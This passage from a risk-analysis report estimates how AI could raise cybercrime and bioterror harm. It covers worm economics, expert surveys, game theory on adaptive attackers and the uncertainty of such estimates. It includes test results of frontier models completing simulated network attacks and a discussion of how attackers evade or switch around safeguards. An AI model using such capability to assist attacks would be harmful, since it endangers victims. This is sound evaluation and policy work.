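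### WannaCry and NotPetya

The most costly attacks on record were worms, which none of these scenarios resembles. A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers without the attacker having to break into each one. Halstead and Righetti model worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many systems, using two attacks from 2017 as reference points.

Both attacks used EternalBlue, an exploit, or code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed it for its own operations, but a group called the Shadow Brokers stole it and published it on 14 April 2017. On 12 May, North Korea launched WannaCry, which encrypted files on about 230,000 systems and demanded payment for their release. On 27 June, Russia launched NotPetya through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. It reached companies abroad through their offices in Ukraine.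 Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

Both attacks could have been far worse. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, which a researcher found and activated within seven hours. NotPetya spread inside company networks but not between them, because its makers wanted to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

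The survey asked about "elite exploits" such as EternalBlue. Such an exploit must spread without any action by the user, let the attacker run any code remotely with at least administrator-level control, and work against more than 10 million systems.

Halstead and Righetti argue that developing such an exploit is the main bottleneck for a destructive worm. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and writing the code, whereas software for encrypting or wiping a victim's files now sells for about $1,000. The timing of past attacks also supports the argument. A dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer lists 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023. Low-skilled hackers launched many of the early ones, but the only two after 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both came within 11 weeks of the leak.

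There is also evidence that carrying out a major attack is difficult even with a working exploit. Thousands of people could have downloaded EternalBlue in April 2017, and some amateurs surely wanted to cause havoc, yet two states carried out the major attacks. Even North Korea's code had serious mistakes. If AI supplied the exploit but didn't help write the worm, many low-skilled attackers might still fail.

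An attacker may not always need an elite exploit. They could combine several weaker exploits, or use AI to build a worm that rewrites its own code to get past defences. Halstead and Righetti's model doesn't include these routes to a destructive worm.

### Capability, willingness and damage

The worm model divides attackers into five classes and gives each class two probabilities for the coming year. Capability is the probability that the class can launch a destructive worm. Willingness is the probability that at least one of its members would do so if able. Multiplying them gives p, the probability of an attack from that class. The probability of at least one attack from any class is

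1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms for the five classes. Each term is the probability that one class does not attack, so their product is the probability of a year without an attack. If there were two classes with a 20% and a 50% chance of attacking, the probability of at least one attack would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 60%. Adding the two chances would give 70%, because it double-counts the years in which both attack. The model then multiplies the probability of at least one attack by the damage from one attack.

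The model counts only the first attack because that attack would change the chance of later ones. Companies might hurry to repair their systems, or other hackers might copy the idea. Halstead and Righetti found these effects too hard to model. They add that developers' safety policies aim to prevent sudden disasters, so the harm that could occur before society reacts is the most relevant to those policies.

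The next table gives the median estimates of willingness from Halstead and Righetti, from the cybersecurity experts they surveyed, and from the superforecasters. The values in the two capability columns are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Attackers | Willingness: Halstead and Righetti | Willingness: experts | Willingness: superforecasters | Invented capability without AI | Invented capability with AI |
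|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | 90% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% | 1% | 25% |
| Teams of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 57% | 18% | 50% | 80% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

With these capabilities and damage of $10 billion per attack, the results are:

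| Source of willingness | Chance of an attack without AI | Chance with AI | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti | 6% | 28% | $2.2 billion |
| Experts | 57% | 81% | $2.4 billion |
| Superforecasters | 22% | 67% | $4.5 billion |

The three groups disagree widely about the baseline risk without AI, but the harm AI adds differs only by a factor of two. States can already build worms in this example, so a higher estimate of their willingness to attack mostly raises the baseline. The experts' figures also leave less room for AI to increase the risk, because the probability of at least one attack can't exceed 100%. With AI, their figures imply an average of 1.3 attacking classes per year, but the model counts the damage from only one attack.

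Halstead and Righetti assume that AI has met the survey's condition (a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can develop elite exploits), that anyone can download the system, and that it has no safeguards. Under these assumptions, they estimate roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in added damage a year, with wide uncertainty intervals.

This is far more than in the comparable rows of Anterola and colleagues' table, where attacks costing at least $3 billion each add only about $10 million a year. The estimates differ mainly because Anterola and colleagues expect newcomers who use AI for the most difficult attacks to fail almost every time, while Halstead and Righetti ask what would happen if many of them acquired a skill that only a few organisations have today.

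The worm model also treats all hackers in a class as equally capable, so a 25% chance that they are capable and an 85% chance that at least one is willing give a 21% chance of an attack. The chance would be higher if instead a random quarter of the hackers were capable. An 85% chance that at least one hacker is willing corresponds to an average of 1.9 willing hackers, if their number follows a Poisson distribution. A quarter of them, or 0.47 on average, would also be capable, which gives a 38% chance of at least one attack. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

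### Direct estimates and disagreements

Respondents also estimated the total risk directly, rather than from capability and willingness. When they assumed that AI had this ability and everyone could use it, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti summarise the direct estimates as a roughly three- to fivefold increase.

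The direct estimates of damage are higher than those from the model, partly because they include every attack in the year. They are also high by historical standards. A fivefold increase to at least $10 billion implies a baseline of $2 billion or more, whereas the combined damage from WannaCry and NotPetya averages about $0.4 billion a year over 1998–2023. Respondents may have included the chance of an attack much worse than NotPetya. A 1-in-50 annual chance of a $100 billion worm would alone add $2 billion a year to expected damage.

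The agreement between the two methods supports the result only modestly. The survey's first round had 21 respondents, eight of them experts, and only four experts answered the second round, which supplied the willingness figures above. Respondents read an early version of the report that left out Halstead and Righetti's own probabilities. But for the model, Halstead and Righetti combined every group's answers with their own damage estimate, which removes one source of disagreement.

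The sharpest disagreement was about the willingness of states and organised groups. History gives some reason to doubt the experts' medians for states. Halstead and Righetti assume that North Korea could have launched a major worm between 1998 and 2009, but no state of its class did so. From this they infer an upper bound of 8% a year, which is one divided by 12 years. The exact form of the rule of three gives a bound of 22%, which is compatible with the superforecasters' 18% but not with the experts' 57%. For the most capable states, NotPetya is the only case in 26 years, or about 4% a year, compared with the experts' 35%. The past could still be a poor guide if relations between these states get worse.

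The disagreement about what mid-level attackers can do matters more for marginal risk, because AI greatly helps an attacker who lacks only an exploit to build a worm but adds little for one who can already build it.

### What the 2026 test results changed

Halstead and Righetti say Claude Mythos hasn't met the condition behind the added $1 billion to $10 billion, but has made that condition much more plausible than it was during the survey. Anterola and colleagues cite an analysis by Chauvin and colleagues in which Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, though its lead in finding flaws is less clear.

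Results on the practice network changed just as quickly. The next table gives the figures Anterola and colleagues collected for models up to April 2026.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
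| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and the other models had 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% between those two budgets and showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker who can pay for more computing might therefore do better than the results in the table.

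The small number of runs limits the conclusions. Anterola and colleagues put the success probability of the earlier 2026 models below 5%, but zero successes in ten runs is consistent with a probability as high as about 26%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is also uncertain, since a gap at least this large in favour of Mythos Preview would occur about 8% of the time even if the two were equally capable.

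For this reason, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on whether a model can complete the full attack at all, rather than on its exact success rate. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the attack under a fixed budget and a number of runs set in advance. No model did so before 2026. The threshold doesn't depend on the $67.9 billion estimate, so even a large error in that figure wouldn't change it.

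SaferAI's inputs are also out of date. Murray and colleagues used a top Cybench score of 55%, but by July 2026 the best score had risen to about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark as too easy. For the parts of the models that depend on Cybench, SaferAI's estimates for a system that solves every task are now a better guide than those based on the 55% score.

### What defenders gain from AI

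All these estimates include the help AI gives attackers but not the help it gives defenders. Defenders can use the same ability to find flaws and repair them. AI can also filter fraudulent emails, detect intruders and speed up the response to an attack.

Anterola and colleagues test how much this could matter for ordinary crime by applying an offset to the first four rows of their table, where they think defenders' AI is most mature. They offer no measurements to support that judgement.

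| Share of the added high-volume crime that defenders prevent | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |

Even if defenders prevented all of it, about $18 billion in losses would remain, almost entirely from attacks on large firms. But defenders could also reduce those losses, along with some of the $500 billion lost to existing crime. If AI prevented 14% of the existing losses, it would save $70 billion, enough to offset the whole $67.9 billion.

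The worm model is just as sensitive. In the example with Halstead and Righetti's own willingness figures, AI raised the chance of an attack from 6% to 28% and added $2.2 billion a year in harm. Defenders could also use AI to remove flaws before attackers find them and to limit how far a worm spreads. If the first halved the capability of every class of attacker and the second halved the damage, the chance of an attack would be about 15% and the added harm would fall to roughly $0.1 billion a year.

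Worms have declined before because defences improved. In 2004 Microsoft made automatic updates the default for Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Email filters also removed the route most early worms had used. Halstead and Righetti think such measures explain why low-skilled hackers stopped launching major worms.

WannaCry shows that finding a flaw first does not always prevent an attack. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited 59 days before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. Some machines were still unpatched when NotPetya came 46 days later, and it stole passwords from them to reach patched ones. AI that finds flaws faster will help defenders less if installing patches takes as long as before. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it fixes, as the automated system that Google described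 in November 2026 did.

Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about a policy that would let vetted defenders use an unrestricted system for four months before its weights became public. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought this would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate release, as would keeping the weights private and adding safeguards. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of either effect. Several doubted that four months would be long enough, and some argued that publishing the weights afterwards would undo much of the benefit. They thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, because sophisticated ones could probably get round them.

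## What happens when attackers adapt?

The models so far assign probabilities to an attacker's decisions, much as an engineer assigns a probability to a valve failing. Unlike a valve, an adaptive attacker changes target or method in response to defences, and may also respond to the risk estimate itself. The US government faced this problem when it tried to estimate the risk of bioterrorism after 2001.

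### The bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006

In April 2004 a presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, and completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment covered 28 agents, 27 of them natural pathogens, and was meant to guide spending on biodefence.

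The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a 2008 review, describes the assessment as an event tree with 17 stages. Twelve stages represented the attacker's side, including how often to attack, which target to choose and which biological agent to use. At the other five, the authorities had a chance to detect or stop the attack. The full tree had about a billion paths, but many ended early, leaving between 1,184 and 192,928 scenarios for each agent.

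Experts, most of them from Battelle, supplied the probability of each branch, often conditional on earlier branches. The software multiplied the probabilities along each path, and then by the estimated deaths. It did this for 500 random versions of each agent's tree, to reflect the experts' uncertainty, and ranked the agents by expected deaths.

### What the reviewers objected to

DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method. In 2008, the council's committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults.

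Some of these were plain errors, such as the formula for the expected number of successful attacks. If each further attack gets past the authorities with probability s, the expected number, counting the first, is 1/(1 − s), or 10 when s = 0.9. The assessment's formula gave 1.25. After the committee pointed out the mistake, DHS's analysts produced a new formula, which gave 91. The committee also doubted that repeated attacks belonged in the model, because a first attack would change every probability in the tree. Halstead and Righetti stopped their worm model at the first attack for a similar reason.

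DHS had also divided all its results by a number it did not disclose, so that the agents' average risks added up to 1. This preserved the ranking of the agents but removed their absolute risk. The National Academies point out that a defence that cut expected deaths from every agent to a third would not have changed any published result. A technology that made every agent five times as dangerous would not have changed the results either, so this kind of scale can't measure marginal risk from AI.

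The committee objected mainly that the model fixed the probabilities of the attacker's choices in advance. Experts had to estimate how likely terrorists were to choose each target and agent, and those estimates then stayed the same. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the modeled probability of terrorists using it would not have risen. The committee wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice from what the attacker wants and knows. The National Academies had already warned in the committee's interim report that nobody had developed event trees to model intelligent adversaries.

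Five members of the committee illustrated the point with the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of planes as the weapon, and that multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

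That argument is incomplete, because an event tree adds up all its paths. Each of a billion paths can have a tiny probability even if an attack is certain. The real problem is how the tree spreads probability among the paths. Suppose a terrorist has 100 options, of which 99 would kill 1,000 people each and one would kill 100,000. Experts who can't tell which option the terrorist prefers might give each a 1% chance, which makes the average 1,990 deaths. But a terrorist who wants as many deaths as possible and knows which option is deadliest will choose that one and kill 100,000.

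DHS replied that the President had set the scope of its assessments and the way it presented results, and that advice on those subjects therefore went beyond a review of methods. This is a better response to the complaint about presentation than to the one about terrorists' choices.

### When attempts and success rise together

The argument soon spread from event trees to the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence, the security version of N × P × h. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, listed several faults in this product, including that it ignores correlation between the terms.

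Suppose a company faces one of two equally likely situations. Attackers make 0.2 attempts a year in one and none in the other, an average of 0.1. The probability that an attempt succeeds is 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other, an average of 0.5. Multiplying the averages gives 0.05 successful attacks a year, but the correct answer depends on whether the attempts occur in the situation where success is more likely.

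| Pairing | First situation | Second situation | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers come when defences are weak | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 0.08 |
| Attackers come when defences are strong | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 | 0.02 |

The general rule is

average of (N × P) = average N × average P + covariance of N and P

The covariance is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Here it is either +0.03 or −0.03. Someone who knows only the averages can't tell which, so they could rank the company incorrectly. Suppose a second company has a constant attempt rate of 0.1 and a constant success probability of 0.6, which gives a risk of 0.06. It looks riskier than the first company when judged by the product of averages, but the first company's true risk may be 0.08.

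The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), written by another committee, covers all of DHS's risk analysis. It calls the three terms a "philosophically suitable framework" for breaking risk into its parts, but concludes that multiplying them is not an adequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism. The committee had no such objection for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, and judged DHS's models of those to be near the state of the art. Unlike a storm, a terrorist may well respond to guards at one building by attacking another.

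The committee distinguished dependence between the terms from feedback, in which a decision that affects one term causes people to behave differently and so changes another. Dependence is easier to handle, because analysts can in principle estimate conditional probabilities and still multiply them. In the example, they would calculate 0.2 × 0.8 and 0 × 0.2 separately and then average the results. The committee did not think a product could represent feedback so simply.

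### Ezell's defence and the reply

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett and colleagues defended using probabilities to assess terrorism risk. They argued that expected consequences are a useful first indicator of that risk. They also argued that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, whether it concerns terrorism, a natural hazard or an engineered system. Ezell had also been involved in the earlier dispute, since DHS had attached to its reply a poll of risk analysts that he ran with Detlof von Winterfeldt.

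Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists can read the estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences there, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. He would then choose the third, and the ranking would be wrong because he had read it. A less confident attacker might instead pick whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, so the experts would do no better than a random number generator.

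Secrecy would solve that problem, but attackers can do their own research. In another example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. An attacker with no more information will choose B, so the defender should protect against B alone.

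Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he carries it out. Otherwise he turns to A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the defences saves 576,000, so the best defence has changed even though neither plan has become easier.

In Brown and Cox's example, letting the attacker research both plans raises the chance of a successful attack. Without research, he always goes ahead with B and succeeds 60% of the time. With research, he attacks only 72% of the time but always succeeds. Brown and Cox nevertheless say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he will call off attacks that are bound to fail. Research makes attempts rarer but successes more common, so the number of attempts alone would be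 a misleading sign of safety. AI systems that let criminals rehearse an attack on a copy of the target could have the same effect.

Ezell answered in a letter with Andrew Collins. He called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when they estimate probabilities. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), the two critics responded that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They referred to this invented record of past attacks:

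| | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For both kinds of attacker, B is about twice as likely to succeed as A. B looks harder in the bottom row only because the elite have so far mostly used A. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If the new defences push attackers towards B, the success rate for each kind will roughly double.

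Data on AI-enabled attacks could mislead in the same way. If criminals with AI choose harder targets than other criminals do, AI-assisted attacks could fail more often overall, even if AI made success more likely against every target.

Ezell also complained that nobody had shown that lessons from such toy examples would scale up to real terrorism. Brown and Cox were right to reply that one counterexample can disprove a general claim, but one counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads people in practice, or by how much. They also cited Philip Tetlock's research to argue that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and fighters slightly worse than chance. Superforecasters' record counts against so broad a claim, though forecasters who do well on ordinary political questions may do worse when the people they are predicting can see the forecast.

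Ezell's position is therefore reasonable for estimating risk while everyone's behaviour stays the same, because someone who must decide today needs some probability, even a poor one. His position is much weaker for predicting what will happen after defences change, which is what DHS mainly used its assessment for.

### Calculating the attacker's choice

The simplest replacement the 2008 review proposed was to turn the event tree into a decision tree. Events such as equipment failure would still have probabilities, but the model would assume that the attacker always chooses the option with the greatest expected damage. According to the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, DHS could have done this with commercial software and much of its existing tree.

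A more ambitious proposal had three moves. The defender invests in protection (d), the attacker sees it and chooses an attack (a), and the defender then limits the damage (m) with whatever the first move paid for. The solution is

min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

The defender looks for the investment that minimizes the loss from the attacker's best response. Cox had recommended a two-move version of this approach.

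AI releases fit this sequence quite well. A developer chooses safeguards, attackers probe them to find the most useful thing they can still do, and the developer responds by closing accounts or tightening filters. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its ability to respond.

Game theory also covers cases in which neither side sees the other's choice first. Suppose an attack on a power company would cost $10 billion, an attack on a port would cost $6 billion, and one security team can fully protect either target but not both. If the attacker can see where the team is, the team should guard the power company, and the attacker will hit the port for a loss of $6 billion. If the team's location is secret, the team can do better by choosing at random, guarding the power company with a probability of 62.5% and the port otherwise. The expected loss is then $3.75 billion,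 whichever target the attacker picks.

The attacker's best reply is also to choose at random, with a 62.5% probability of attacking the port. An expert would probably have named the power company as the more likely target because it is worth more. The committee wanted a model to calculate probabilities like this one. Its own game-theoretic version repeats the calculation with many randomly drawn sets of losses and counts how often each choice is best, so as not to miss a threat that comes a close second.

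All these models need an assumption about what the attacker wants. The National Academies assume that attackers try to maximise whatever the defender is trying to minimise, and cite a captured al-Qaeda manual as support. If an attacker has other aims, the defender does better than the model predicts, so the assumption is cautious. It can also be far from the truth. NotPetya's makers, for instance, deliberately limited its spread. A model that assumed they wanted to maximise damage would have predicted a figure closer to the $100 billion worst case than to the actual $10 billion.

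The proposed models also leave out the attempt rate. The committee told DHS to remove the stage for the frequency of attacks, calling it "a distracting embellishment". That makes sense for dividing a fixed budget among defences, since the best division may not depend on whether attacks come once a year or once a century, but an estimate of expected annual harm needs a rate. For AI misuse, an analyst could still estimate the number of attempts and use the model only to calculate which method the attackers use.

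The committee accepted that each of its alternatives might be inadequate alone, and it was unknown how long one of them would take to run on problems of realistic size. It also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. This can reveal options the analysts missed, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget between defences.

### Correlation in models of AI misuse

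The same criticism applies to models of AI misuse because AI can make attackers both more capable and more willing. In the worm example from the section on scenario models, ten groups a year each had a 0.1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of being useful to them. If it is, attempts double to 20 and the success probability rises to 0.5%. If it isn't, nothing changes. Multiplying the average number of attempts (15) by the average success probability (0.3%) and the damage per success gives an expected loss of $2.25 billion a year. The correct figure is $2.75 billion, because the extra attempts occur only when the success probability is also higher.

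Differences between people can matter much more than that. In Righetti's biological model, the PhDs are both the most skilled group and the most likely to try. Multiplying the averages for all 220 million people would give a baseline of about 0.0018 attacks a year. Righetti's grouped figures give 0.0087, nearly five times as many.

Dividing the population this way uses conditional probabilities and removes most of the error from differences between the groups, but it can't remove correlation within a group. The few graduates who would attempt such an attack may be unusually determined or unusually disorganised, and we can't tell which from the average graduate's success in a laboratory.

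### Safeguards when attackers can switch

How much a safeguard helps depends partly on how attackers respond to it. Suppose an AI system assists 1,000 criminal attempts a year: 600 use method A, with an average harm of $100,000 per attempt, 300 use method B at $80,000, and 100 use method C at $30,000. The total harm is $87 million a year. The developer can add either a strict filter that cuts the harm from each A attempt to $10,000 or moderate filters that halve the harm from both A and B. The last column assumes that criminals whose method has become less effective switch to whichever method is then most damaging.

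| Safeguard | Annual harm if nobody switches | Annual harm if criminals switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | $87 million | $87 million |
| Strict filter on A | $33 million | $75 million |
| Moderate filters on A and B | $45 million | $48 million |

If nobody switches from A to B, the strict filter saves $54 million, more than the moderate filters save. With switching, all of A's users move to B, so the strict filter saves only $12 million, while the moderate filters still save $39 million.

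The strict filter will look like the better choice under a frequency model that holds each method's attempts constant, or under a set of scenario models that treats each method separately. Anterola and colleagues' table has this weakness. It lists a separate increase in attempts for each of the ten kinds of attack, with no link between them, so criminals who give up one kind aren't counted under another.

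Switching has precedents outside AI. The National Academies mention terrorists who switched from hijacking planes to bombing them. In 1988 the bombers of Pan Am Flight 103 checked in their suitcase in Malta, where the airline had minimal security, and it reached the plane in London without another inspection. Attackers can also switch AI systems, as the hacker traced by Acronis did. When they do, a safeguard may reduce the harm done with one company's product but have much less effect on the total harm.

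How much harm a safeguard prevents depends on what the blocked attacker does instead. Different kinds of cybercrime bring in broadly similar sums, so a blocked criminal may do nearly as much damage in another way. Few other attacks could cause harm on the scale of an epidemic. In Righetti's model, each release of a virus causes an average of 500,000 deaths. If a safeguard prevents one release and the attacker instead carries out a shooting that kills 20 people, the safeguard has still prevented almost all the expected harm. It would fail only if the attacker could still cause an epidemic some other way, such as with help from a rival AI system or a skilled accomplice.

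### What conditional probabilities leave out

Analysts can include some of this feedback by making separate estimates for each policy. They would estimate how many criminals would use method B if the developer filtered method A, and use that number only for that policy. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for epidemics when it surveyed experts on the total risk with and without safeguards. The experts could allow for attackers who got around the safeguards, but their answers don't show whether they did.

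Asking experts about each step separately quickly increases the number of estimates they must make. The experts on SaferAI's ransomware panel each gave 50 best guesses per round. Comparing three sets of safeguards would take 150, and for the later ones the experts would have to predict how attackers would react to measures that nobody has tried. The 2008 committee thought any expert would find it daunting to work through an attacker's whole decision and then state the result as a probability.

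Even a full set of conditional estimates contains only what the defender's experts know. Brown and Cox therefore recommend robust optimisation, in which the analyst lists all the attack probabilities consistent with the evidence and picks the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the table above, the worst case is $75 million for the strict filter and $48 million for the moderate ones, so a developer with no idea how many criminals would switch should choose the moderate filters.

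This rule works well when the possible losses are of similar size. With catastrophic misuse, they may include an epidemic that kills millions, and that worst case can outweigh every other consideration, including the benefits of releasing the system. The analyst has to decide which possibilities are plausible enough to include, which is close to estimating a probability.

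## How far can an untested estimate be trusted?

Until an AI-enabled epidemic happens, analysts can't check its estimated probability against events. They can only look for the ways such estimates usually go wrong and calculate how much each could change the result. Reactor engineers and NASA once had the same problem, and later accidents gave some idea of how accurate their estimates were.

### Errors that multiply

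A scenario model multiplies many probabilities, so small errors in the same direction compound into a large one. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and attackers who reach a step have a 90% chance of passing it. Their chance of completing the attack is 0.9^10, or 35%. If a panel estimates 70% for every step, it gets 0.7^10, or 3%. None of the ten estimates looks absurd, but their product is too low by a factor of 12.

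Errors in random directions matter much less. Each 70% estimate is too low by a factor of about 1.3. If the steps were less likely, so that errors could go either way, ten independent errors of that size would typically make the product wrong by a factor of only 2.2. Analysts should therefore worry most about anything that pushes all the answers the same way, such as a misleading briefing or a poor benchmark that informs every answer.

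Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. High confidence in the conclusion requires even higher confidence in every claim that supports it. With ten independent claims, 95% confidence in all of them requires about 99.5% in each. Murray and colleagues think giving each number a range and running a simulation still allows confident conclusions. That is true only if the ranges are sound, since ten ranges that are all too low produce a final range that is too low.

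When the evidence covers several steps at once, the best remedy is to combine them into one estimate. If 10 of the 50 groups recorded as having obtained the equipment went on to succeed, an analyst should use that 20% instead of multiplying four guesses about the steps in between.

### Narrow questions or one direct question

Some critics would drop the chain and ask experts for the final number, such as the expected damage in the year after a release.

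Some evidence supports splitting the question up. Specialists in elicitation cite O'Hagan (1988) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996) as evidence that people judge the parts of a problem better than the whole, though this research is decades old and didn't concern AI. Experts on SaferAI's panels also said narrower questions were easier to reason about. Narrow questions also make it easier to check that everyone has the same attack in mind.

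The main argument for asking experts directly for the overall risk is that a model leaves out whatever its designers didn't think to include. For example, more criminals may join in if attacks become profitable, and governments may intervene if the damage mounts. An expert who gives a single figure can allow for both. Experts who agree on every step may also disagree about the overall risk. Suppose ten experts accept every number in a chain that multiplies to 35%, but when asked directly, five say 5% and five say 60%. None of them believes the model's result, but readers of a report that gave only the 35% wouldn't know that.

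Direct answers can also be badly wrong. In their worm survey, Halstead and Righetti considered the direct estimates of total baseline damage implausible because they were about ten times what past attacks would suggest.

Analysts can ask both kinds of question and investigate any large gap between the answers. Either the model has left something out or the experts haven't thought the total through, and averaging the two numbers would hide which problem caused the gap.

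### Medians, means and false precision

Righetti's 90% interval for the baseline probability of an epidemic attack runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year. A lognormal distribution with that interval has a median of 0.17% and a mean of 0.39%, or 2.3 times the median. The general formula is

mean / median = exp(σ² / 2), where σ = ln(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.29

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The gap between mean and median grows quickly as the interval widens.

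| Upper limit divided by lower limit | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 70 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 50 |

Expected harm depends on the mean, so reporting only the median understates it. Adding the medians for different kinds of attack also gives too low a total. For ten kinds of attack with the distribution above, the medians add up to 1.7%, but the expected number of attacks is 0.039 a year, or about one every 26 years.

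The mean depends heavily on the values experts know least about. In Righetti's estimate, the highest 5% of values contribute about 36% of the mean, while the lower half of the distribution contributes only 10%. Doubling his upper limit from 1.4% to 2.8% would have raised the median by about 40% but nearly doubled the mean. A careful report should give the mean, the median and the interval, and show how much the results change with a different distribution. Halstead and Righetti tried both lognormal and beta distributions, and their median damages typically changed by less than 20%.

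That comparison also suggests how many digits are worth reporting. If the choice of curve alone can change a result by nearly a fifth, the difference between $2.2 billion and $2.4 billion means nothing. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat their figures as order-of-magnitude guides, and their 90% intervals span a factor of 10 to 100. But even a wide interval can be too narrow, because it includes only the uncertainty the analysts put into the model.

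### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the calculation is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The total is

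0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 = about 11 in a million

Ten of those eleven chances in a million come from the possibility of a mistake. If the report's calculated risk had been one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million.

The same applies to a claim that something is impossible, which sets only the first term to zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example from the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, but the chance of an error somewhere in the argument must be far larger.

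Ord and colleagues collect evidence on how often technical arguments fail. According to one statistical model, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

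An untested estimate can be wrong because of a flaw in the theory, the model or the calculation. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. A fault tree for misuse can similarly leave out a route to harm, and this is probably a more serious danger than bad arithmetic.

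Ord and colleagues argue that when a calculated risk is extremely low, uncertainty is more likely to raise it than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. They also consider the chance that their own paper is wrong. In their example, their correction raises a report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the weighted result is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

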